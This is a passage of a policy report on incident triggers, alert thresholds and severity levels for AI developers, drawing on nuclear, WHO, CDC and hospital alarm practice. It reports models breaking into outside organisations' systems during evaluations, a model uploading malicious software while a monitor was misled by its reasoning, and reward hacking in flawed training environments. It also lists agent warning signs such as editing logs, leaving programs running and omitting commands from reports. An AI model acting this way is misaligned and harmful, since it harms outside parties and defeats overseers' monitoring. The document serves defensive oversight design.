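Using both a percentage and a fixed number of clients makes sense. A firm with 300 clients passes the 10 percent threshold at 31, while a bank with five million passes the fixed threshold at just over 100,000, or 2 percent of its clients. An AI developer with hundreds of millions of users would need the fixed number even more, because an incident affecting 10 percent of them would already be a catastrophe.

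DORA also lets firms estimate the number of clients affected when they can't count them, so they don't have to wait for a final figure. But some incidents will fall just below any set of numerical thresholds. For example, a 90-minute outage that affects 90,000 of a bank's million clients and costs €95,000 meets none of DORA's thresholds for clients, duration or cost.

### Five kinds of trigger

NEI sorts its triggers into symptoms, barriers and events. This scheme, Annex 2 and DORA together suggest five kinds of trigger that would be useful at an AI developer.

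An **unconditional trigger** applies whether or not anyone has confirmed harm. Examples are a single case of smallpox and an attack inside a nuclear plant's protected area, which is a Site Area Emergency even if the attackers have damaged nothing. Unconditional triggers work well for events that are so rarely innocent that discussing them first wastes time, but they miss any event left off the list. Covid-19 was not among the four diseases that countries must always notify, so in its first weeks notification depended on the questions used to assess unlisted events.

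Staff can apply a trigger for the **loss of a barrier** even when nobody understands the cause of a failure, because they only have to know which protections still work. The trigger misses harm that occurs without a barrier failing, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions during ordinary use.

Counting barriers can also mislead an AI developer, because its barriers may share a point of failure. A fuel rod's cladding and a concrete building are separate physical objects, but the isolated environment in which a test runs, the network filter around it and the control for stopping the test may all depend on the same administrator's account. A person or model that obtains that account could defeat all three at once. The company should therefore list what its barriers share, and treat the loss of a shared account as the loss of every barrier that depends on it.

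A trigger based on a **measured quantity** is good at catching problems that grow, and it settles arguments about scale. It can miss problems that stay just under the threshold or are intense but brief. For example, NEI's 2012 guidance had a trigger for releases above twice the permitted limit for at least 60 minutes. Staff were not allowed to average the readings, so a release at four times the limit for 30 minutes did not count.

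The trigger for 10 gigabytes leaving a server that holds model weights has a similar gap, because a thief could stay below it by sending nine gigabytes a night. Adding a trigger for the weekly total would close most of that gap.

A **combination of signs** is useful when each sign alone is usually innocent. During a shutdown, operators may be unable to measure the water level in the reactor for 30 minutes because a gauge has failed. If a drainage tank is also filling unexpectedly, the water may be leaving the reactor. Under NEI's triggers, the two signs together count as evidence that the core is uncovered. Annex 2 combines its two answers in a similar way.

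A trigger that requires a combination of signs may not be met when there is only one alarming sign. For example, an outbreak that is very serious but expected, local and unlikely to affect trade gets a yes only for seriousness. These triggers also fail when different teams see different signs and nobody puts them together.

The last kind of trigger is **judgement by the person on duty**. Each of the four nuclear emergency classes has a trigger for other conditions that the person in charge judges serious enough to declare it. NEI kept these triggers in 2024 while deleting many others. Judgement can catch events that nobody thought to list, but it depends on someone who may be tired, new to the job or afraid of looking foolish. The nuclear version is better than a general instruction to report anything worrying, because the person in charge compares the event with the written definition of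 a class.

### Rewriting "serious misaligned behaviour"

Suppose a developer's incident plan tells responders to escalate "serious misaligned behaviour". A misaligned model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and specialists may need weeks to decide whether a model has done that. Whether the behaviour is "serious" depends on consequences the responder can't yet see. Two sensible responders could therefore disagree about the same alert, and the one who didn't escalate it could reasonably defend that decision.

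The table gives this trigger and four others that are about as bad, with a replacement for each.

*Illustration only: the numbers are invented, and a developer would have to choose its own.*

| Kind | Badly written | Rewritten | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Serious misaligned behaviour | A model in training or testing has used, or tried to use, a password or key that is not on the list for its run | Login records, list of issued keys |
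| Loss of a barrier | Containment is compromised | The network filter has let a test environment connect to an address off the approved list, or the filter's log has been blank for 10 minutes | Log of the network filter |
| Measured quantity | Many users are getting dangerous answers | On a released model, the filter that blocks help with weapons has been off for 10 minutes, or more than 1,000 requests have bypassed it | Filter status, request counter |
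| Combination of signs | The model seems to be hiding something | Within 24 hours, one agent has done two of these: edited or deleted a log; left a program running after its task ended; requested access that its task file does not list; left a logged command out of its own report | Command log, task file, automatic comparison of log and report |
| Judgement | Anything concerning | Fifteen minutes after an alert, the responder cannot name a cause and point to a record that supports it | The alert and the responder's notes |

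Responders can apply all of the rewritten triggers without judging the model's goals. If an agent tries an unlisted password, the responder escalates whether the agent is pursuing a hidden aim, is overeager to finish a task, or is using a password that an engineer forgot to add to the list.

The barrier trigger includes a blank log because NEI advises that the person in charge should consider treating a barrier as potentially lost if nobody can monitor it. A network filter normally writes to its log every few seconds, so the responder can check for a ten-minute gap.

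The judgement trigger is adapted from the notification rule in the eCFR, which requires plant staff who have reported an event to tell the NRC immediately about plant behaviour they do not understand. The need for a supporting record matters most for this trigger. In the case of the 40 gigabytes, the responder had a plausible explanation but no record that the backup had started. The responder should also be free to escalate sooner and for any reason.

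Software can, and probably should, check most of these conditions and phone somebody automatically. NEI advises plants not to rely on operators' memories under stress, and suggests putting reminders in the procedures operators are already using. At an AI developer, the alert could show the trigger, the relevant log entry and the number to call. A person is still needed when the software fails or the problem fits none of its rules.

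Each rewritten trigger is narrower than the vague phrase it replaces, so five precise triggers may together cover less than "serious misaligned behaviour" appeared to. A developer will need more than five, plus the judgement trigger for incidents that none of them covers. Precise wording can also need revision after it is in use. In June 2026, a request to clarify one of the triggers in NEI's new version was pending before the NRC.

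### Why a trigger should not wait for confirmed harm

Staff may struggle to apply a trigger that includes "and has caused harm", a condition some developers may want to add so that executives aren't woken unnecessarily. A developer can often see the cause of an incident but not the damage. Its logs record what a model did and which controls failed, but the damage may be on another company's servers or affect a user who never complains.

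In the case of the agent on the contractor's server, the developer's logs showed the login, but only the contractor could say whether the copied files were valuable or whether the agent had broken anything. A trigger that required harm to an outside company could not have worked, because the responder would have had to ask the contractor about harm before escalating. Only the chief executive could decide to contact the contractor, and the chief executive would not have known about the login until somebody escalated.

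Waiting is also a problem when the damage comes much later than the cause. If a filter fails for an hour and a user obtains instructions for making a weapon, the developer can know about the failure within minutes but may only hear of the consequences months later, from the police. By then it has lost the chance to suspend the account or find other users who did the same.

Nuclear operators declare a General Emergency when they can reasonably expect a serious release, without waiting for people to receive a dose of radiation. NEI explains that declaring early gives state and local officials as much time as possible to protect the public. CDC's alert mode had a similar purpose.

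Operators do have to confirm that the reading is real, but this is much less work than confirming harm. NEI wants them to check the instrument, compare it with a related one or look at the equipment directly, quickly enough to declare on time. For the agent's login, the responder would check that the record came from the live system and that no approved test explained it, which might take five minutes. If the responder still can't tell after that, the safer choice is to escalate.

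A trigger based on causes will produce more false alarms than one based on confirmed harm. NEI acknowledges that overestimating a threat is also dangerous, because people can be hurt in an evacuation. Escalation inside a company is much less drastic than an evacuation, because it doesn't commit anyone to withdrawing a model or making a public announcement.

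## Choosing thresholds: false alarms against missed incidents

Any threshold short of escalating everything or nothing produces some false alarms and some missed incidents. If the people writing a trigger can estimate even roughly how much harm each kind of error does, they can find the threshold with a short calculation.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that an alert is real, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. If the responder escalates, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, because the call is wasted only when the alert isn't real. If the responder does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Escalating is the cheaper choice when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

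p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a false alarm wastes ten hours of people's time, and a miss does as much harm as wasting 10,000 hours. The threshold for escalating is then a 10 / 10,010, or about 0.1 percent, probability of a real incident. At that threshold the developer accepts 1,000 false alarms for each real incident it catches, because 1,000 false alarms do as much harm as one miss.

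This threshold is much lower than most people would guess. A responder who calls an alert "almost certainly nothing" may mean it has a one-in-fifty chance of being real, which is twenty times the threshold. The people who write the triggers should therefore do the calculation before an incident. For example, the trigger for 10 gigabytes leaving a server applies even when the responder has a good explanation.

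C_miss should include only the harm that escalating would have prevented. Calling leaders while a thief is still copying the weights could prevent a great deal of harm, more than calling them the next day.

### What the rule leaves out

Nobody knows how much harm a stolen model or a set of weapon instructions would do, but sometimes the decision to escalate is the same across a wide range of estimates. If a missed incident is between 100 and 10,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating lies between about 1 percent and 0.01 percent, so staff should escalate an alert with a 5 percent chance of being real. But if the people setting the threshold treat the harm from a missed incident as unlimited, the threshold falls to zero and staff have to escalate every alert.

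It may be easier to ask leaders how many needless calls they would accept to avoid one missed incident. A head of research who answers "twenty" has chosen a probability threshold of 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent. If the same person says that a missed theft would ruin the company, the two answers conflict, and it is better to find that out before an incident.

The rule also assumes that someone is free to deal with every alert. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the company's account of its risks, describes automated monitors that read samples of Anthropic's internal model traffic. A filter then removes false positives and leaves about 50 cases a week for researchers to review by hand. If reviewers have time for only 50 cases, a false alarm may push a real case out of the queue, so it does more harm as the queue fills.

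Lowering a threshold does not help detect incidents in unmonitored traffic. According to rud.is, Anthropic's monitors covered all the model's output in some common agent set-ups but only 0.2 percent of some other traffic in which models used tools.

Finally, the rule leaves out the option of escalating later. Often the responder can spend five minutes checking a log first, which does little harm and may show whether escalation is needed.

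### When real incidents are rare

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of tests that measure how well its Claude models can hack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, or about one in 23,500, in which a model broke into the systems of real organisations.

A hypothetical detector catches 95 percent of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. The table shows what it would produce on these runs, alone and with another check that has the same error rates.

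*Illustration only: a hypothetical detector applied to the number of runs in Anthropic's July review.*

| Stage | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | Chance that a run is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 6 | 141,000 | 0.004% |
| Flagged by one check | 5.7 | 1,410 | 0.4% |
| Flagged by both checks, with independent errors | 5.4 | 14 | 28% |

With one check, about one alert in 250 (0.4 percent) is real. That is above the cost rule's threshold of 0.1 percent, so staff following the rule would call a leader more than 1,400 times, and no leader would keep answering. With both checks, there are about 19 alerts and more than a quarter of them are real, but the chance of missing a harmful run is slightly higher.

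A high detection rate means little if a system also raises many false alarms. In its September 2026 assessment of the incidents, Anthropic tested the filters that stop customers from using its released models to hack. The filters would have blocked all three incidents Anthropic tried them on, but they triggered near the start of each run, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Anthropic leaves these filters off during such exercises because they flag so much.

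### Why two checks may make the same mistake

The figure of 14 false alerts depends on the two checks making unrelated mistakes. That assumption is weak when both read the same transcript, and weaker still when both are language models with similar training. If one check also flags a tenth of the harmless runs that the other flags, about 141 false alerts remain.

Checks can also miss the same incidents. Anthropic tested one of its offline monitors, which read transcripts after the event, on the run in which its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor, also a Claude model, classified the activity as permitted. When researchers removed the written reasoning and left only the actions, the monitor flagged about 50 percent of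 them.

A second monitor reading the same reasoning would probably have added little. But if the reasoning were hidden from every monitor, they could miss other incidents. Anthropic thinks the monitor would have flagged another of the incidents only because the model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it.

It seems better to run one monitor that sees the model's reasoning and one that doesn't, and to look closer if either flags a run. If the monitors make independent mistakes at the rates in the table, this would catch nearly all of the six harmful runs but wrongly flag about 2,800 others. The next check should use evidence that doesn't depend on the model's account of what it was doing, such as a network log of the addresses it contacted.

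### Anthropic's larger scans

The July review missed an incident from January because Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set in which models also had internet access. Staff came across that set, and the incident in it, in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. A different threshold would not have caught the incident, because the transcripts were never in the review.

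Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including records from its red team (staff who attack its models to find weaknesses), other evaluations and training. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

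The design is sensible because a model can't break into an outside company without a connection. A simple search for signs of one should therefore miss few real cases, and the more intensive review checks for something different. Even so, if Claude's review had wrongly flagged 1 percent of the transcripts it read, people would have had 92,000 false alarms to check.

Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A scan with a 50% chance of catching each incident would find all four about one time in sixteen. Claude was also reviewing transcripts written by Claude models, so it may have accepted the same kind of reasoning that misled the offline monitor. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that few other developers could run a search on this scale, and that Anthropic still took until August to find an incident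 from January.

Anthropic ran another large scan after finding that contractors had used its models for eleven months without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The traffic came to about 133 million exchanges, according to rud.is. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a Claude model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. After exclusions, 62 remained, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

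Sorting flags by sender adds information that the text may not contain, so it is closer to an independent check. But rud.is describes the remaining 62 transcripts as those that did not come from red-teaming, and The Next Web reports Anthropic's view that a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its contractors. Excluding transcripts by job title could therefore have removed those of the person the scan was looking for.

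### When reviewers dismiss correct flags

A flag is useful only if its reviewer takes it seriously. During training, models practise on automatically scored tasks called training environments. Some of these environments have flaws that let a model score well without doing the task, and a model that practises on them may learn to cheat.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says that by spring the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to judge each flag from the automated monitors. Reviewers dismissed some flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic does not say how often this happened.

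Real problems were fairly common here. When Anthropic froze changes for about a month in April, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them. If 100 environments in 1,000 are flawed, the hypothetical detector would raise 95 correct flags and 9 false ones, so a reviewer should start by assuming a flag is correct. Anthropic's real monitors may be much less accurate, and the company says it wants to make them more precise.

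Anthropic is also tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A developer could go further by requiring a written reason for every dismissal and having someone else re-examine a random sample of them. Without that sample, the developer can count its false alarms but has little idea how many real problems its reviewers have dismissed.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospital monitors sound so often that nurses may come to respond more slowly, an effect known as alarm fatigue. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues measured this effect by filming 36 nurses for 210 hours in patients' rooms at a children's hospital (*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, 2015). They recorded 5,070 alarms. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87.1 percent in intensive care and 99.0 percent on an ordinary ward needed no action.

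The researchers then timed responses to potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They compared these times with the number of needless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

*Modelled response times, in minutes, from Bonafide and colleagues.*

| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | Ordinary ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
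| 30–79 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 |

On the ward, most of the difference came from the slowest responses. After a patient had 80 or more needless alarms, a quarter of the potentially critical alarms went unanswered for over 57 minutes, although the median response time was no longer than for patients with fewer needless alarms.

The study can't show that the needless alarms caused the delays. It was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were, and a nurse with a very sick patient may have both more alarms and less time. Nurses also knew they were on camera.

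In *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, Livernois reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms in a later study at the same hospital needed action. That is about 0.4 percent, the same share as with one check in the hypothetical case. Yet Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses answered the alarms that mattered in under a minute on average. They seem to have been good at predicting which ones those were.

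Nurses see the same patients all day and have plenty of practice deciding which alerts to respond to slowly. An on-call responder at an AI developer may never have seen a real case of stolen weights, and so has much less to go on.

Lost trust in alarms may also be slow to return. MDedge's *Alarm reductions don't improve ICU response times* describes a hospital programme that cut alarms without speeding up responses. The doctor who presented the work in 2017 thought staff might take years to relearn that alarms need an answer. A developer should therefore be cautious about launching a noisy trigger and planning to tune it later.

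Alert fatigue can reverse the usual trade-off, so that adding a check reduces the number of missed incidents. Suppose leaders act properly on 60 percent of the real alerts when one check produces 1,400 alerts, and on 95 percent when two independent checks produce 19. They would deal with about 3.4 of the six harmful runs with one check and about 5.1 with two, even though the second check wrongly dismisses some real cases.

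### Separate thresholds, and a rule for doubt

Looking closer, telling a leader and stopping immediately have different downsides, so each needs its own threshold. Stopping can also mean anything from ending one test run to withdrawing a model that customers use.

*Illustration only: thresholds from the cost rule, if failing to act on a real incident costs 10,000.*

| Step | Cost if unnecessary | Take the step when the chance is above |
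|---|---|---|
| Look closer | 1 | 0.01% |
| Stop one test run | 5 | 0.05% |
| Tell a leader | 10 | 0.1% |
| Withdraw a released model | 2,000 | 17% |

Given these costs, staff or software should stop a test run on weaker evidence than they need to wake a leader. Anthropic now does something similar with a classifier it built to watch for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, in that order. Withdrawing a released model needs far stronger evidence, so the leader responsible should have the answers on the information-requirements list before deciding.

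The thresholds have to fit the staff available. If leaders can deal with five calls a week and the trigger produces forty, the developer should improve the "look closer" step or raise the threshold in writing, with a leader's approval. Otherwise, tired reviewers will raise it themselves by dismissing flags, and nobody will know what the actual threshold is.

"Look closer" should have a time limit, such as the fifteen minutes in the judgement trigger, after which the responder passes any unexplained alert to a leader. Responders also need a rule for when they can't choose between two steps. A reasonable one is to take the stronger step if staff could undo it by morning, and otherwise to phone whoever has the right to decide.

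## Linking severity levels to people, powers and deadlines

A developer's severity level matters only if it changes who acts, what they may do or how soon they must do it. WHO and CDC both attach people and resources to their levels, though CDC's staff did not always understand what the levels meant.

### What a WHO grade releases

Under its *Emergency response framework* (2024), WHO grades an emergency by how much WHO itself has to do about it. A separate assessment rates the risk from low to very high, so a dangerous outbreak may still get a low grade if the country can cope.

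*WHO's three grades, simplified from its framework.*

| Grade | WHO's response | Who coordinates support for the country office | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited | A counterpart in the regional office | Regional director |
| 2 | Moderate, and always beyond the country office's capacity | An incident manager in the regional office | Regional director |
| 3 | Major to maximal, drawing on the whole organisation | Incident managers in the regional office and at headquarters | Regional director or the head of WHO's emergencies programme |

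Grading an emergency gives WHO staff money and powers they would not otherwise have. Before grading, WHO can spend at most $50,000 from its emergency fund on an event. Afterwards, it aims to release up to $500,000 from the fund within 24 hours of approving a request. Emergency procedures for administration and spending also come into force, and WHO must appoint an incident manager in the country within 24 hours. The grade also determines how much delegated authority managers have, according to *Introduction of HR in emergency*, part of WHO's staff manual.

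The WHO regional emergency director chairs a call with the country office and headquarters, and all three levels must agree on the emergency's grade. They consider the scale, urgency and complexity of the event, the local capacity to deal with it, and the risk that WHO will fail to deliver. WHO admits that objective thresholds for these are difficult to establish. Within six hours of the call, the regional emergency director sends round a form with the grade, the reasons for it, the incident manager's name and the time of the next meeting.

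WHO aims to finish the risk assessment within 72 hours of verifying an event and to grade the event within another 24 hours, for a total of four days. But WHO's *Assessment and Grading*, another part of the manual, tells staff to begin responding as soon as the assessment shows a need, without waiting for the grade.

An AI developer can't hold a three-way call at two in the morning before deciding how serious an alert is. Each trigger should therefore have a starting severity level, as in the 40-gigabyte case, and a call can correct it later.

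WHO's scheme also has two flaws that would be easy to copy. At Grade 3, senior officials have up to 48 hours to agree on which of them is accountable, which can leave accountability unsettled in the worst emergencies. And the head of the emergencies programme has 48 hours after grading to inform WHO's Director-General, who has only 24 hours (48 in another chapter) to inform the UN Secretary-General. A developer should put all its deadlines on one timeline before adopting them, because such mismatches are hard to see when the deadlines are in different paragraphs.

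### CDC's levels, and what staff thought they meant

CDC numbers its levels in the opposite direction, so Level 3 is the lowest. At that level, specialists lead the response with their own program's staff and perhaps some help from the emergency operations center. Level 2 involves many people from both the program and the center, and urgent work may continue after office hours. Level 1 is a round-the-clock effort by the whole agency. By 2016, CDC had used Level 1 four times, for Hurricane Katrina, H1N1 influenza, Ebola and Zika.

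Since "level three" can mean the lowest or the highest, a developer would do better to give its levels names.

The 2011 review of CDC's operations center found a more serious misunderstanding. CDC had several levels of activation, but many staff seemed to think that coming to the center at all meant full activation, and may not have known about the smaller kinds of help it offered. Staff who believed this had good reason to wait, and some programs did come late. The reviewers suggested other reasons for the delays, including a fear of creating false alarms, scientists' habit of relying on themselves, and a belief that the center made more work than it saved.

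The reviewers recommended a menu of services that programs could use without formal activation. A responder at an AI developer should likewise be able to get help from a second engineer or ask a lawyer a question without declaring an incident.

### How many levels to have

Until September 2025, the International Health Regulations let WHO's Director-General declare only one level of global alert, the "public health emergency of international concern". In January 2020, WHO first held off declaring Covid-19 an emergency, then declared one within about a week. Health Policy Watch's *Laws Governing Global Health Emergencies Need Reform, Experts Say* reports that the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said at the time that the system needed a "yellow light" as well as red and green, so that health systems could start preparing earlier.

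The argument for a yellow light is that people hesitate to raise an alarm with large consequences until they are sure. Verfassungsblog points out that WHO declares an emergency only when an event is already acute and has started to spread between countries. Helen Clark, co-chair of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, similarly complains in Cullinan (2026), *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'*, that by the time an emergency is declared, it is already too late for many people.

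The opposing argument is that governments ignore the alerts they already have. Wenham and colleagues (2021), in *Problems with traffic light approaches to public health emergencies of international concern*, blame states' refusal to act together on expert advice rather than a lack of alert levels. A committee that reviewed the regulations after Covid-19 largely agreed, according to Devex's *Could a mid alert system work for health emergencies*.

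The mpox response supports them. WHO declared mpox a global emergency in 2022, and wealthy countries got vaccines while the Democratic Republic of the Congo, at the centre of the epidemic, got none. Cullinan quotes the panel's report author, Els Torreele, as saying that by 2023 a new variant was spreading there and "nobody was really listening" until the second declaration in August 2024. The first emergency declaration had not been enough to get vaccines to the Congo, so it's hard to believe that an intermediate alert would have been.

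Countries considered a lower-level "early action alert" but rejected it and added a new top level, the "pandemic emergency". The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) defines this as a global emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four conditions: it is spreading widely within several countries, it exceeds what their health systems can handle, it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, and it requires rapid, coordinated international action. For each of the first three, a high risk of it happening is enough.

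Zhang and Guo (2025) defend this choice in *To tier or not to tier*. They cite the review committee's observation that most countries stepped up their response substantially only after WHO called Covid-19 a pandemic in March 2020, although the word then had no legal force under the regulations. This is weak evidence, because cases were rising fast and many governments might have acted that month anyway. They argue more convincingly that, once the Pandemic Agreement is in force, the new level will activate parts of it, such as those on sharing technology and distributing health products. The rejected lower alert would have carried only non-binding advice.

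WHO used the new scheme in May 2026, when it declared an Ebola outbreak in the Congo and Uganda a global emergency but not a pandemic emergency. CBS News' *WHO says Ebola not a "pandemic emergency"* reports that the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called WHO "a little late" in identifying the outbreak, which WHO's specialists thought had probably begun a couple of months earlier. An extra level would have made little difference during those months, because nobody had yet detected the virus.

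A developer is better placed than WHO to use intermediate levels. A chief executive can order staff to act, while WHO mostly has to persuade governments, so the objection that nobody will respond to an intermediate alert carries less weight inside a company. But every extra level adds a boundary for tired people to argue about, so the developer should merge two neighbouring levels if they bring in the same people, with the same powers and deadlines. This will probably leave most developers with three or four levels. Nuclear plants use four classes, which is enough to distinguish problems for a single responder, problems for a team lead, problems for executives and problems that threaten people well beyond the company.

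### Raising and lowering a level

In WHO (2026), Tedros told reporters that the Ebola declaration was the first that a Director-General had made before convening the emergency committee. He consulted the two countries' health ministers and declared the emergency on a Sunday. The committee met on the Tuesday and agreed. For urgent decisions, it seems good to have one person raise the alarm and a group check it afterwards.

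Under the amended regulations, the Director-General must consult the affected countries and follow the procedure that involves the committee before ending a global emergency.

A developer can also let any employee who sees that a trigger has been met declare the corresponding severity level. This is safe if declaring a level only summons people and starts deadlines. The chief executive keeps the power to withdraw a model, so a junior engineer who declares the highest level by mistake wakes the chief executive unnecessarily but does little damage.

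Lowering a severity level should require the agreement of two people, one of whom has not been working on the incident. People who have been up all night want the incident to be over and may accept a harmless explanation too easily, as NASA's managers did with the foam strike on Columbia. This rule will tend to keep levels high for too long. At five in the morning there may be no second person to ask, so an incident that turns out to be only a data backup will keep its level for a few more hours. The person in charge can send most of the staff home in the meantime.

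#### When a question stays unanswered

The regulations also give the Director-General and the affected country 48 hours to agree on whether an event is a global emergency. If they can't agree, the decision goes through the committee procedure, so the country can't block a declaration just by prolonging the talks.

A developer could apply the same idea to its information requirements. If nobody can say by the deadline whether a system is still acting or whether anyone outside the company is affected, the incident automatically moves up a level. This rule should not apply to every question. Staff may miss a deadline because a question is difficult, and "why did the model do it?" could push any incident to the highest level. The automatic rise should also stop one level below the highest, because by then the chief executive is involved and can judge what the missing answer means.

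#### When a leader does not answer

WHO doesn't allow consultants to be incident managers. It does allow an incident manager to have a deputy, whose powers the manager delegates in writing. An AI developer's plan should name a deputy for every decision right and set the time after which the right passes to the deputy, such as the 20 minutes in the 40-gigabyte case. The deputy needs the same passwords and reports as the leader to be able to use the right.

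If the deputy doesn't answer either, the most senior person on the call should be able to take any step that staff can reverse by morning. Public statements and permanent deletions would have to wait. A leader who joins late should say when they are taking over, because otherwise two people may each think they are in charge.

### Closing an incident

The reviewers of CDC found that most responses seemed to "run out of steam" instead of ending according to a plan. CDC often used a modified version of the national system. In the original, planners start preparing to stand down almost as soon as a response begins, but the reviewers thought the modified version might have made this step less formal. They wanted a structured procedure for ending a response and a fixed tour of duty for everyone involved, because people were less willing to volunteer for work with no clear end.

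An AI developer has an additional reason to close incidents properly. If everyone just returns to normal work, nobody decides whether a stopped run may restart or a temporary password should expire. Extra access that the company granted in a hurry may stay in place for months, and an intruder could find it.

WHO's emergency grades expire, which forces staff to decide whether to keep an emergency open. WHO reviews each grade about every three months and removes it after six, unless staff extend it or give the emergency a separate "protracted" grade.

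The same default would be risky at an AI developer if it closed an incident that nobody had contained. A safer deadline would trigger a meeting, say after 24 hours at the higher levels and a week at the lower ones, at which someone must close the incident or give a reason for keeping it open. The closing condition should be something staff can check, such as a failed login with the old password. "The situation is stable" is a poor condition because people will apply it once they lose interest in the incident.

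### Whether a responder may stop an expensive run

The power to stop a large training run is the hardest to assign. Executives will worry that a nervous employee could waste a large sum of money by stopping a run overnight. But if the responder has to phone someone first, the company must accept whatever happens before that person answers.

Suppose a training run uses 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each, or $100,000 an hour. If the responder stops it because of a false alarm, the company loses perhaps half an hour of work since the last saved copy, half an hour while a leader looks at the evidence, and an hour to restart. Those two hours cost $200,000. Losing two hours of a test on 100 chips would cost $400.

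Asking permission before stopping the run has no downside if the alert is false, but if it is real, asking allows additional harm during the half-hour it takes to get permission. The rule for weighing false alarms against misses then gives the probability that the alert is real above which the responder should stop the run without asking.

*Illustration only: all costs are invented.*

| What is running | Cost of a needless stop | Harm from half an hour's delay | Stop without asking when the chance is above |
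|---|---|---|---|
| Small test of an agent that may have reached outside systems | $400 | $20 million | 0.002% |
| Large training run in which the model may have reached outside systems | $200,000 | $20 million | 1% |
| Large training run with a flaw in how it scores answers | $200,000 | $10,000 | 95% |

The answer for the small test hardly depends on the estimate of harm. Even if half an hour's delay caused only $2 million of damage, the threshold would be 0.02 percent. There is no good reason to make a responder ask permission before stopping an evaluation.

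For the large run, the answer depends much more on the kind of problem. A scoring flaw may be serious, but it has usually been there for days or weeks, so another half-hour will add little harm. If a model or an intruder may be acting on systems outside the run, the harm can grow every minute, and even a 1 percent chance of this is enough to justify losing $200,000.

The responder should therefore be allowed to stop any evaluation, and any training run in which a trigger suggests that something is reaching beyond the run. For other problems in a training run, the responder should phone the head of research, and may stop the run if neither the head nor the deputy answers within 20 minutes. Anthropic's escape classifier already ends tasks before alerting anyone, and the responder should be trusted to make the same decision.

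One reasonable objection is that ten needless stops a month would cost $2 million and delay the model, but a developer with that many has a bad trigger and should fix it. Another is that stopping a run can destroy evidence, such as the contents of an agent's working memory, so the control should save the run's state first if it can do so within seconds. A third is that someone who has stolen a responder's account could use it to halt training. That would be expensive, but an intruder with that much access could probably do worse.

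A responder who has the power to stop a run may still be afraid to use it, because an unnecessary stop could mean explaining a $200,000 mistake to their manager. WHO addresses this fear with a "no regrets" policy. It sends enough staff and money at the start of an emergency and promises not to blame anyone if less was needed. Staff must still document and justify their spending at the time. A developer could make the same promise about stops, provided the responder records which trigger was met. Staff will have little reason to trust the promise until someone has stopped an expensive run unnecessarily and kept their standing in the company.

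The head of research should decide whether to restart, because a restart can undo the protection that the stop provided. That decision should be made within a fixed time. Each hour of delay on the large run costs another $100,000, and if decisions often take a day, responders will learn not to stop anything.

### A one-page scheme

The scheme below has four levels, which take their names from whoever is in charge.

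*Illustration only: a severity scheme for an invented AI developer. Times run from the moment the alert appears. Legal deadlines for telling authorities apply separately.*

| Level | Example triggers | Decision-maker | Immediate powers | First report | Closes when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Responder** | A model in testing tries a password that is not on its list, and the login fails | On-call responder | Stop that run; block an account; change a password | In writing to the team's lead within 1 hour | The lead and the responder agree on a cause and have a record that supports it |
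| **Lead** | A test environment connects to an unapproved address; a filter's log is blank for 10 minutes; nobody can explain an alert after 15 minutes | Security or safety lead; next lead on the rota after 20 minutes | Cut a server off the network; stop every run on it | By phone to the lead within 15 minutes (20 for an unexplained alert) | Someone who did not do the blocking has tested it, and a second lead agrees |
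| **Executive** | Suspected theft of weights; a model enters another organisation's systems; an answer about containment or outsiders is overdue | Head of research for runs; chief executive for released models and outside notices; deputies after 20 minutes | Stop all runs of the model; restrict or withdraw that model; warn outsiders. The lead keeps the powers above | By phone to the lead within 15 minutes; the lead reaches the chief executive within another hour | Staff have tested containment and warned those at risk, and an executive from outside the response agrees |
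| **Company** | Someone outside is using stolen weights; serious harm continues and staff can't stop it | Chief executive; deputy after 20 minutes | Withdraw any model; halt all training; spend beyond the budget; ask the government for help | By phone to the chief executive within 30 minutes, and to the board's safety committee within 4 hours | The chief executive and the committee's chair agree |

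Suppose that at 11:00 on a Sunday an agent in a test tries an unlisted password and fails to log in. This is a Responder-level incident, so the responder stops the run and starts writing the report. At 11:20 the responder notices that the network filter's log was blank for twelve minutes that morning. This meets a Lead trigger, so the responder phones the security lead.

The lead needs to know whether the agent reached an outside address during the gap. Only the cloud company that rents out the servers can say, and its support desk hasn't replied by the 12:20 deadline. So the incident moves to the Executive level, even though nobody has found anything new, and the lead phones the chief executive.

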